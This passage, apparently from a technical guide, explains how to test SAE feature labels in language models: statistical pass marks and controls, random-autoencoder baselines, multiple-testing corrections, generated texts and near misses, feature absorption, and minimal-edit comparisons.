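This lets us define failure in advance. Suppose the label requires a sensitivity of at least 80%. It passes if the lower bound on sensitivity is above 80%, fails if the corresponding upper bound is below 80%, and is otherwise undecided. With 20 texts, only a perfect score passes, 12 or fewer hits fail, and 13 to 19 leave the label undecided. With 100 texts, 87 or more hits pass and 72 or fewer fail, so the undecided range shrinks from about a third of the possible scores to about a seventh.

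The calculation assumes that the texts are independent. Twenty sentences that a language model wrote in response to one prompt may share a topic, a length and a sentence pattern, and a feature that responds to the pattern will fire on all of them. These sentences then provide much less evidence about the concept than 20 independent texts would.

### Rare concepts

Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, which makes small rates of false firing important. Take a feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 that also fires on 1% of texts without the concept, and suppose that one text in a thousand contains the concept. Among 100,000 texts, 100 contain it, and the feature fires on 90 of those. It also fires on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 texts. The share of its firings that involve the concept is

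90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

The share of correct firings would be much higher in a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching texts. With 50 of each, the same feature would fire on about 45 matching texts and, on average, 0.5 non-matching texts, so about 99% of its firings would be correct. Both figures are correct, but only the 8% applies when the feature is used to flag matches in ordinary text.

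This result counts against the claim that the feature fires only on the concept. The feature could still be useful as a first filter, because a text on which it fires is about 80 times as likely to contain the concept as a random text.

For half of the firings to involve the concept, the false-firing rate would have to be about 0.09%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-matching texts with no firings, which is often impractical if a person has to read them. It takes less reading to estimate the share of firings that involve the concept directly, by running the model over a large corpus, drawing perhaps 100 texts at random from those on which the feature fires, and counting how many contain the concept. The sample has to come from all firings above the threshold, since the strongest ones usually fit the label best.

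### Shuffled labels and matched features

A tester also has to know how well a wrong label would do. The simplest control gives each feature another feature's label. Huang and colleagues' shuffled labels had an F1 score of zero, but fitting a linear probe to each neuron's activation raised their score to 0.29, compared with 0.60 for the real labels. A tester who tunes a threshold for the real labels should therefore tune one for the shuffled labels too.

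Shuffled labels are an easy control to beat, because a label about cooking will rarely fit a feature that responds to legal text. A harder control keeps the concept and changes the feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used easy and hard controls on SAEs for two models in Pythia, a family of small open language models. The study trained the SAEs on 60% of the data, matched each feature with a concept on another 20%, and tested the matches on the remaining 20%. It accepted a match if the concept's token was more than four times as common after the feature fired as in general.

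The 16 easy controls were random directions, features with scrambled coordinates, noisy copies of features and features that almost never fire. All of them failed the fourfold criterion, so it looks strict. The study then ablated the 600 features that passed by the widest margins, to test whether this damaged predictions of the concept more than other predictions. The hard controls were features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different concept. Ablation supported 45% of the 405 features that could be tested this way, and 0.5% of the hard controls.

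The matched controls show that the association with a concept is informative, since otherwise the two percentages would be about the same. The 45% also shows how much easy controls can leave unresolved. But the other 55% aren't all mislabeled, because the ablation test can miss real effects. To measure how often it does, the study built positive controls, which are directions designed to affect the concept. For the larger model, these often gave the wrong result, so they could not validate the test. For the smaller model, the test detected 90% of them and supported 40% of the features. Switching features on where they are normally inactive supported 65%. A prediction about a feature's effect should therefore specify the intervention.

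### Random autoencoders as a baseline

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires even if training found nothing meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B model, with 73,728 features per SAE and 500 million tokens of training text.

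Each of the three baselines restricts what the autoencoder can learn. In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction stays at its random starting value, and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it can rotate by at most about 37 degrees.

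To label features, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 active ones at random from each SAE and had GPT-4o mini describe each one from up to 15 of its top-activating texts. They scored each description by detection, using 50 texts on which the feature fired and 50 random texts on which it did not. Overall, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. One baseline feature was described as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which would look like a good label in any collection.

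The baselines also did well on other tests. Probing asks how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Editing asks whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. These are the results for one common type of SAE:

| SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Probing | Editing |
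|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which somewhat overstates how well the baselines do. The scores they quote, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, come from two different baselines, and no single baseline does that well on both. Over three training runs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The label scores come from a single run.

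It is also debatable how random the best baseline is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any soft-frozen decoder direction can reach a direction chosen in advance. But the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, is free to learn. A soft-frozen feature could therefore learn to respond to deadlines, and its label would then be true as a claim about firing. The high label scores show that a score of 0.9 on this test is weak evidence about whether a feature is a unit of the model's own workings, but they are no evidence that such labels are false.

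In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were mostly the common ones. Real activations have a more complicated structure, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the experiment confirms that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well and still learn the wrong features.

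Someone testing labels can use these baselines by running the same test on features from a frozen SAE and reporting both scores. If the trained SAE scores 0.90 and the frozen one 0.87, most of the score comes from something other than what the SAE learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues used random non-matching texts, so harder ones might widen the gap.

### Fresh texts and many features

A tester can't test a label on the texts used to write it, because the explainer chose the label to fit them. Oikarinen and colleagues make separate data a general requirement. Guo and colleagues likewise selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. If the tester narrows a label because it failed a test, the revised label needs to be tested on new texts, since the revision was based on the texts from the failed test.

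When many features are tested, some will pass by chance. If 10,000 features have no connection to their labels and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass. A common remedy is Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false pass. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then relaxes the limit slightly for each p-value after that. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used this method to find which of 24,576 features in GPT-2 small fire differently when the model fails a task. The smallest p-value had to be below about two in a million, and 146 features passed.

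The other remedy tolerates some false passes but limits their expected share among all passes, known as the false discovery rate. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ kα / K

where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value and α is the target rate. The first k features pass. The guarantee requires independent tests or a certain kind of positive dependence. Otherwise, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), the rate can exceed its target by a factor of up to roughly log K. For 24,576 features that factor is about 10, so a target of 5% could in the worst case mean 50%. SAE features aren't independent, because the tester usually measures them on the same texts and several may respond to parts of one concept.

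Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with dependence by giving every feature a synthetic double, known as a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the real features but carry no further information about the outcome. A classifier then predicts the outcome from both sets, and each feature gets the score

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

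If a feature has no real connection to the outcome, its score against its knockoff is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of very negative scores therefore estimates how many of the very positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features of an SAE for a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selected 129 features as related to sentiment.

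Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when its effect is too weak to detect or when it responds to something other than sentiment. The knockoffs are also generated as if the features were normally distributed, which is a poor description of values that are mostly zero. Passing shows only that a feature is associated with sentiment, which isn't enough to show that any particular label is right.

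It also doesn't predict what will happen when someone changes the feature. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" when completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association with the task hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this case after the fact as an illustration, but across four models, predictions based on such associations got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of ablations that had any effect. A tester should therefore write separate predictions for firing and for effects, and state the direction of each effect in advance.

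### Tests that allow early stopping

Ablation experiments take a lot of compute, so testers like to check the results as they come in and stop once the results seem clear. With ordinary p-values, this raises the false positive rate. When there is no real effect, a tester who checks five times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will still report one about 14% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) raises this concern about intervention experiments in general and proposes confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when the tester stops.

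*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies the same idea to SAE features and combines it with control of the false discovery rate. It measures evidence with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the feature has no effect. An e-value is like the money a gambler holds after starting with 1 and betting that the effect exists. If there is no effect, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and no rule for when to stop can make them profitable on average.

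For instance, a tester could run the model on each text with and without the feature and bet half of the current sum that ablation makes the prediction worse. A correct bet multiplies the sum by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. If ablation is no more likely to hurt than to help, the average factor is at most 1. Eight correct bets in a row multiply the sum by 1.5^8 ≈ 26, which exceeds the threshold of 1/0.05 = 20 for rejecting the hypothesis of no effect for a single feature at the 5% level.

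With K features, the tester sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K / (kα). The first k features pass. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α however the tests depend on each other. The reasoning is short. If R features pass, each of them has an e-value of at least K / (Rα), so each false pass contributes 1/R to the share of false passes, which is at most α/K times its e-value. Adding these up gives

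share of false passes ≤ (α / K) × (sum of e-values of features with no effect)

Each e-value in the sum averages at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the right-hand side averages at most α. The e-values don't have to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Khera tested the method on GPT-2 small with a task in which the model must work out who received something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Of 89 candidate features, six passed at a target rate of 5%, which required an e-value of about 297 for each. Knockoffs found none on the same data. Five of the six features had published interpretations that fit the task. In an artificial task with known answers, the method produced no false passes in ten runs.

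That perfect record may be partly because the procedure is conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that it often produces far fewer false passes than its target allows, and misses real effects as a result. A tester who uses it will probably fail to confirm some good features, particularly those with small effects.

Khera's test also checks whether the model needs the feature for a task, by betting that ablation hurts performance. A feature can be necessary even if its label is wrong. To test the label, the tester could instead bet that ablation hurts predictions involving the labelled concept more than it hurts other predictions, or more than ablating a matched control does. The statistics stay the same as long as the bet is fair when the label is false.

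## Generating inputs that match the label and near misses that do not

After writing down predictions and pass marks, the tester needs texts to test them on. Texts that contain the labelled concept measure the feature's sensitivity, and texts that lack it measure its specificity. A language model can write matching texts in minutes, but the feature may not activate on them even when its label is roughly right. Texts without the concept are even easier to find, but most are poor tests because almost any label would predict that the feature stays inactive on them.

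### Writing texts from the label

In the simplest test of sensitivity, the tester gives a language model only the label and asks it for texts that contain the concept. The tester then runs these texts through the model being studied and its SAE, and counts how many activate the feature. EleutherAI calls this generation scoring. It requested ten texts for each of 300 labels from a GPT-2 SAE with about 131,000 features, and found that for a significant fraction of the labels, the generated texts did not activate the feature. It suggested that either the generator was too weak or the labels left out context that the features need.

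*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two labels that failed in this way. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels, described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it. The feature responds to material about the programming language Dart, and texts written from a label that mentioned Dart activated it strongly. The other label was about third-person singular verbs, but its feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

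The label for the Dart feature is roughly on topic but far too broad, so a generator that writes typical web development texts will rarely mention Dart. The other label also covers its feature's trigger, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, but the feature does not depend on the grammar. *SAEExplainer* uses both cases to show the advantages of its own explainer, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

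Generation scoring favors narrow labels. The label "dog" would get a perfect score for a feature that fires on all pets, because none of the generated inputs are about cats. So the tester also has to sample corpus passages on which the feature fires.

### Writing texts from examples instead

When a text written from the label fails to activate the feature, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing the feature without its label. They show a language model texts that activate the feature, ask it to write similar ones, and measure how many of the new texts activate the feature. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the examples include a record for eating watermelon, and the new texts include a list of ingredients for a sorbet.

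For each feature, Tian and colleagues search two million tokens of text and collect 15 snippets, each containing an activating token and the ten tokens on either side. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five are sampled with a preference for strong ones. They then prompt GPT-4.1-mini with the snippets to write ten new texts in a single reply, because separate requests gave less varied texts. In early trials, they also put an automatically written label in the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. From reading samples, they believe the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

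The study includes a feature only if it has at least 15 activating snippets, which excludes rare features. The feature must also still fire on at least 90% of those snippets when the surrounding text is removed. Otherwise, a feature that does not fire on a short new text might only need a longer context.

The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met both conditions. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some scored very low. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated label score. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

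Since each feature had only ten texts, chance could account for some of those 82. A feature that fires on 80% of such texts in the long run would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. It would almost never fire on two or fewer, so chance is less likely to explain the 23. These estimates assume that the ten texts are independent, which they may not be, because they come from a single reply.

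The new texts may also have been poor imitations of the examples. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with activating examples for a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the texts that did activate the feature as indistinguishable, and gave all 16 texts written for other features one of the two lowest ratings.

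The samples are small, and one annotator was an author of the study. The feature might also track a property that people don't notice. But a label in ordinary words would probably miss that property too, and would then wrongly predict that the feature fires. The human check therefore supports treating the feature's failure to fire on these texts as evidence against a label that covers them.

A generator that copies its examples would make a feature look more sensitive than it is. Tian and colleagues checked for copying by measuring the longest run of tokens that two texts shared. Long copied passages were rare. A new text and an activating example shared a run of at least five tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two activating examples and 4.3% for two new texts.

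### Sensitivity in wider dictionaries

Tian and colleagues also compared 29 SAEs of different sizes for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Seven SAE designs from another collection, trained on Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model, were also less sensitive when they had more features. These included Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid problems that come with scale. Among SAEs with the same number of features, sensitivity was higher in those that let more features fire at once. In the Gemma comparison, both trends remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fire.

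The entry conditions complicate the comparison because they excluded 51% of features in the narrower Gemma SAEs and 79% in the widest ones. The averages describe fairly common features that need little context, which are a minority in the widest SAEs. It is unclear how the excluded features would have changed the result. Among the included features, sensitivity was almost unrelated to how often a feature fires.

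Tian and colleagues note that wider SAEs tend to have more interpretable features. With a wider SAE, the labels may therefore look better while the features fail to activate on more of the inputs their labels describe.

### Why a matching text can leave a feature silent

One reason a feature may not fire on some inputs that match its label is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in its place. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that fails to fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead. Absorption happens because SAE training rewards sparsity.

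Suppose the model represents mathematical text with a vector m, and adds a vector a when the mathematics is algebra. Let both have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. The SAE has to rebuild m + a for a text about algebra, and it can do so exactly in two ways:

| | Math feature | Algebra feature | Features active | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | Direction m, activation 1 | Direction a, activation 1 | 2 | 2 |
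| Absorption | Direction m, activation 0 | Direction (m + a)/√2, activation √2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Absorption uses fewer features and a smaller sum of activations, so training that penalizes the sum or limits how many features can fire will favor it. The math feature will then fire on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. Its label will probably still be "mathematics", because the explainer receives only mathematical excerpts, none of which shows that algebra is an exception.

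The algebra feature's direction now includes m, so the information that the text is mathematical is still there. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against inferring from an inactive feature that the information is absent. But a monitoring system that relied on the math feature alone would miss every text about algebra.

If absorption is the cause, the misses should cluster in one part of the concept, and one other feature should fire on most of them. That feature's decoder direction should also overlap with the silent feature's direction. In the example, their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

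Firing patterns are not enough to establish that two features are parent and child. A common method is to look for pairs in which the child fires only when the parent does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that this often pairs features whose concepts are unrelated. The method would also miss full absorption, because the parent does not fire when the child does.

The generator can also make a label's score misleading. A weak generator may write texts that don't contain the concept, and Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model than the one they used, performed poorly on the task. A generator whose texts are too similar is harder to notice, because each text looks fine on its own. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Given the label "the word stop", a generator might write only sentences with "don't",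 and the label would get a perfect score even though the feature doesn't fire on "stop" in most other contexts. If the generator wrote only "bus stop", the same label would score zero.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) measured how much variety can be lost when a model is trained to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. It drew eight texts per feature and estimated how many were distinct. The estimate was 2.2 for the trained generator, 2.9 for texts from a corpus, and 3.4 for texts by a language model that had first read 16 corpus excerpts.

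Labels written from the trained generator's texts matched only 38% of other excerpts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for labels written from corpus excerpts. The paper attributes this to training that rewarded the single best text and did not encourage variety. The experiment is about writing labels, but texts this uniform would also leave much of a label untested. A tester can get more variety by listing the cases the label covers and requesting a text for each, or by showing the generator varied corpus excerpts.

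Using the label in one batch of texts and activating examples in another helps to narrow down the cause:

| Texts from the label | Texts from activating examples | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly active | Mostly active | The label names something that activates the feature | Whether the texts cover all the cases in the label |
| Mostly silent | Mostly active | The label is too broad or names the wrong property | Whether texts from a narrower label activate the feature |
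| Mostly silent | Mostly silent | Absorption, missing context, an unreliable feature or a weak generator | Whether the texts contain the concept, whether longer texts help, and which other features fire |
| Mostly active | Mostly silent | The label covers only one of several patterns in the examples | Whether the examples fall into separate groups |

Before anyone uses the table, a checker who doesn't know the activations should check that the generated texts on which the feature doesn't fire contain the concept. Each batch should also include some fresh corpus texts on which the feature does fire. If the checker can't tell these from the generated texts, a weak generator probably doesn't explain why the feature didn't fire.

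To test whether context matters for a feature that seems to respond to a single word, EleutherAI placed the word among 19 random tokens and measured how often the feature still fired. Many features in GPT-2's early layers still fired, so a label that mentions context would be too specific for them. A feature that fires on "Hates" only in film titles should not fire among random tokens. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent, SAGE, that proposes several labels for a feature and designs experiments to choose between them.

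### Where near misses come from

Randomly chosen texts are a weak test of a label's specificity, and EleutherAI expects the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become rarer and more specific. Suppose a judge model uses the label "web development instructions" to predict which texts activate the Dart feature. It correctly accepts all the texts about Dart. If 1% of the random texts are about web development, it wrongly accepts those and correctly rejects the rest. Its average accuracy on the two groups is 99.5%, even though the label is far too broad. If the texts that don't activate the feature are instead all about web development in other languages, the judge wrongly accepts every one, and its average accuracy falls to 50%.

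In this example, the hard texts contain the labelled concept but the feature doesn't fire on them, which shows that the label is too broad. Strict near misses lack the labelled concept. For "Arabic script", they might include Hebrew script or Arabic words in Latin letters. If the feature fires on these, the label is too narrow or the feature isn't specific. A tester needs both kinds of text. The web development label would pass a test that used only strict near misses, because the Dart feature doesn't fire on texts about, say, database administration, and the label implies that it shouldn't.

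Researchers could ask a language model to write near misses, but EleutherAI cautions that models aren't good at consistently writing text that almost contains a concept, so a person or a second model has to check the results. Researchers also need to decide in advance whether some borderline cases match the label. For example, Persian uses a modified Arabic alphabet, so whether firing on Persian text counts for or against the label "Arabic script" depends on whether the label includes modified alphabets.

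The tester can also search a corpus for sentences similar in meaning to those that activate the feature. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and the tester takes the sentences whose vectors are closest to those of the activating sentences. This works well when the label is about a subject, because the search returns other texts on related subjects. It should work less well when the label is about grammar, because the sentences closest to one with a plural noun will mostly share its topic, and many will also contain plural nouns.

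Near misses can also come from the SAE itself. EleutherAI finds features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity with that of the tested feature, and uses texts that activate these neighbors. The idea comes from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Neighbors are often features split from the same concept, and a precise label should distinguish between them. EleutherAI's initial version did not fully account for texts that activate both the neighbor and the tested feature. A tester can avoid this problem by keeping only texts that do not activate the tested feature.

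Absorption can make such a test misleading. If the neighbor of a math feature is an algebra feature that absorbed some of its cases, the texts on which the math feature does not fire will be about algebra. A judge given the label "mathematics" will predict that the math feature fires on them, and the test will count an error. The label is indeed inaccurate, but no narrower subject would fit, because the feature covers mathematics except for the absorbed algebra cases. An accurate label would have to state that exception.

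Decoder similarity can also be high for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction, which each SAE used 38 to 106 features together to reconstruct. If this direction accounts for 30% of the squared length of each of two decoder vectors, and both point the same way along it, it adds 0.3 to their cosine similarity even if they share nothing else. Only about 1% of active features help reconstruct the direction, but in the models where it dominates most, they take many of the top places in rankings by ablation damage, and testers may choose features from such rankings. Removing the direction from both decoder vectors before comparing them would solve this problem.

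The rate at which a feature fires on near misses shouldn't be read as its error rate in ordinary text, because the tester selected the near misses for being difficult. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of texts with the concept and 30% of near misses, and each kind makes up one in a thousand ordinary texts. In 100,000 ordinary texts, the feature fires on 90 texts with the concept and 30 near misses. If it fires on nothing else, 75% of its firings fit the label.

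### Close negatives and structured labels

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (NeurIPS 2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi evaluate and improve labels using close negatives, which are non-activating sentences selected by similarity. They report that these sentences falsify labels more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods of writing labels.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes a recall bias in detection, where random negatives do little to penalize an explainer for an imprecise label. Close negatives address this because any unnecessary broadening of the label could make it match one of them.

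Ma and colleagues also replace the single-phrase label with a structured one made up of components. This suits features with several meanings. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' neurons responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short phrase could describe it accurately, but a label with separate parts could list all three. A tester could then write matching texts and near misses for each part, and find that one part is accurate and another is not.

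A drawback of the structured format is that a label with more parts can fit almost any set of excerpts. If an explainer wrote a separate component for each of 15 excerpts, the label would cover all 15 but might predict nothing else. New activating texts will expose this problem because they fall outside the list, but close negatives may not, since very narrow components exclude most of them.

Ma and colleagues write the labels with a tree-based explainer that refines them over repeated rounds. They report that both the structured format and the explainer improved label quality. They also used their method to study how features' complexity and number of meanings change from layer to layer.

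### When many features share one label

Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their strongest grade of evidence for labels that pass tests on hard negatives and distinguish the feature from similar ones. For the second requirement they cite McCann, who they say tests whether one explanation also fits unrelated features. McCann proposes such a test but doesn't run it. McCann's data show how often people gave different features the same label.

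The labels come from a public collection that researchers wrote by hand for features of Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model. McCann counted 722 features but only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

McCann also calculates how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking one feature out of N takes log2 N bits of information, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. If n features share a label, someone who reads the label still needs log2 n bits to find the right one. Averaged over all the features, this remainder is 2.85 bits, so the labels supply

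9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits

or 70% of the total. A remainder of 2.85 bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

These figures exaggerate the problem for someone testing labels within one SAE. The 101 features for plural nouns come from two language models and 18 layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in many places, so giving all of these features the same label needn't be a mistake. The label "she" is more worrying because it describes ten features at a single location, so someone who reads that a model used its "she" feature can't tell which of the ten it was.

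The researchers' own notes suggest that some of the shared labels are also inaccurate. According to the notes, features labeled "plural nouns" fire in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. A feature that fires only on plurals in algebra would not fire on plurals in recipes, so a sensitivity test with varied texts would show that its label is too broad. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes with qualifications such as "mostly" or "except" that the labels leave out.

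Detection can't reveal that two features share a label. If they fire on the same texts and have the same label, they get the same score, however high. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature f, the tester finds the k features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each such neighbor g, the tester draws pairs of texts:

t+ activates f but not g

t− activates g but not f

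A judge model takes f's label and estimates the probability that f fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which t+ gets the higher probability, averaged over the neighbors. If f responds to plurals in scientific text and g to plurals in dialogue, the label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, and the judge can do no better than chance. With the label "plural nouns in scientific text", it should give t+ the higher probability.

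McCann's score counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gives both texts the same probability would push the score toward 0 instead of the intended 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would correct this. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the method takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. The paper reports no results for the method.

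McCann's alternative takes less work: it divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. If 101 features were labelled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009. This is a poor measure of whether a label is true, because adding another accurately labelled feature lowers the score of every feature that already has that label. Rewording a label also avoids the penalty, since "nouns in the plural" would count as a different label.

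McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more than those written by experts, but hasn't measured this. Longer labels could lower a count of identical strings, even if their meanings overlap just as much. The discrimination score avoids this problem because it depends on what the judge can predict from the label, not on its exact wording.

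## Minimal edits that separate the concept from its usual wording

Even a well-chosen near miss differs from an activating text in many ways, so if a feature fires on only one of them, the tester can't tell which difference mattered. A minimal edit narrows the possibilities by changing one property of a text and keeping the rest the same. This helps most when a concept nearly always comes with the same cue, as gratitude often comes with the word "thank", because the tester then can't tell from ordinary texts whether the feature responds to the concept or the cue.

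### Why edited pairs are stronger evidence

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, tested image features with separate sets of pictures. A feature from the model CLIP fired on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the sidewalk pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. This fits the label "Brazil", although Machu Picchu differs from Rio in much more than its country. A feature from another model, DINOv2, also fired on Brazilian pictures, but the images in a large collection that activated it most were of lamps. Replacing the Brazilian flag with the Argentine one in the same photograph would leave fewer possible explanations for a change in a feature's activation.

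Pairs also give more precise estimates. Suppose a feature's activation varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 2, while the change caused by an edit has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the tester compares 25 matching sentences with 25 unrelated ones, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.57. With 25 edited pairs, it is 0.5/√25 = 0.1. An effect of 0.35 would be hard to detect in the first comparison but clear in the second.

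An edit also tests what causes the feature to activate. A language model computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding, so any larger difference in activation between the original and edited sentences comes from the edit. The comparison still doesn't show which property of the edit mattered, since replacing one word can change meaning, spelling and grammar together.

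### Concept and cue in four cells

Suppose a feature has the label "expressions of gratitude", and most of its top excerpts contain the word "thank". The tester writes many sets of four sentences, in which gratitude and the word "thank" each occur with and without the other, and averages the feature's activation in each cell. Here is one such set, with invented averages:

| | "Thank" present | "Thank" absent |
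|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I want to thank you for fixing my bike." 6.0 | "I'm so grateful to you for fixing my bike." 0.4 |
| No gratitude | "I refuse to thank you for fixing my bike." 5.5 | "I refuse to pay you for fixing my bike." 0.2 |

The effect of the cue is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the concept is the average difference between the rows:

cue effect = ((6.0 − 0.4) + (5.5 − 0.2)) / 2 = 5.45

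concept effect = ((6.0 − 5.5) + (0.4 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.35

The word "thank" raises the activation about 16 times as much as gratitude does, so the label names the wrong property. "The word 'thank'" would be a much more accurate label.

A tester who compared only "I want to thank you" with "I refuse to pay you" would have found a difference of 5.8 and probably accepted the label. That difference always equals the sum of the two effects, here 5.45 + 0.35, so the tester couldn't tell from it how much each effect contributes.

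The two averages can hide something too. These three invented features all have a cue effect of 2.9 and a concept effect of 2.9:

| The feature fires fully on | Both | Cue only | Concept only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and concept together | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Either one | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | −5.8 |
| Both, with each adding half | 6.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

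The last column is the effect of the concept when the cue is present minus its effect when the cue is absent. It is 0.3 in the gratitude example, so the averages describe that feature well. A large positive interaction means the label has to mention both properties, as in "the word 'thank' when it expresses gratitude".

The tester also has to decide which cues to test. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) lists patterns that can explain a feature without any reference to meaning: exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, boilerplate, markup, punctuation, local syntax and the spelling of programming terms. It includes the list in a prompt for a judge model, which reads ten excerpts that strongly activate the feature. The feature counts as a concept only if one meaning fits at least six of the excerpts and no rule about form is sufficient by itself. This method finds suspicious cases with little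 effort. But if "thank" and gratitude appear together in all ten excerpts, the excerpts can't show which one the feature depends on, so the tester has to separate them by editing.

For some labels, one cell has to stay empty because the concept can't appear without its usual form. Arabic script, for example, can't be written without Arabic letters. The tester can instead treat the Arabic language as the cue and compare Arabic in its own script, Arabic in Latin letters, Persian in its modified Arabic script, and Persian in Latin letters.

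### Choosing and checking the edits

Several kinds of edit can fill the four cells, and each can change more than the tester intended.

| Edit | Example | Intended change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "thank" becomes "pay" | Removes the cue, the concept or both | The new word brings associations of its own |
| Negation | "I want to thank you" becomes "I don't want to thank you" | Removes the concept and keeps the cue | The sentence becomes longer and more hostile |
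| Paraphrase | "thank you" becomes "I'm so grateful to you" | Removes the cue and keeps the concept | The meaning shifts, or another cue replaces the first |
| Translation | "thank you" becomes "merci" | Replaces all the wording and keeps the concept | The feature may depend on the language |
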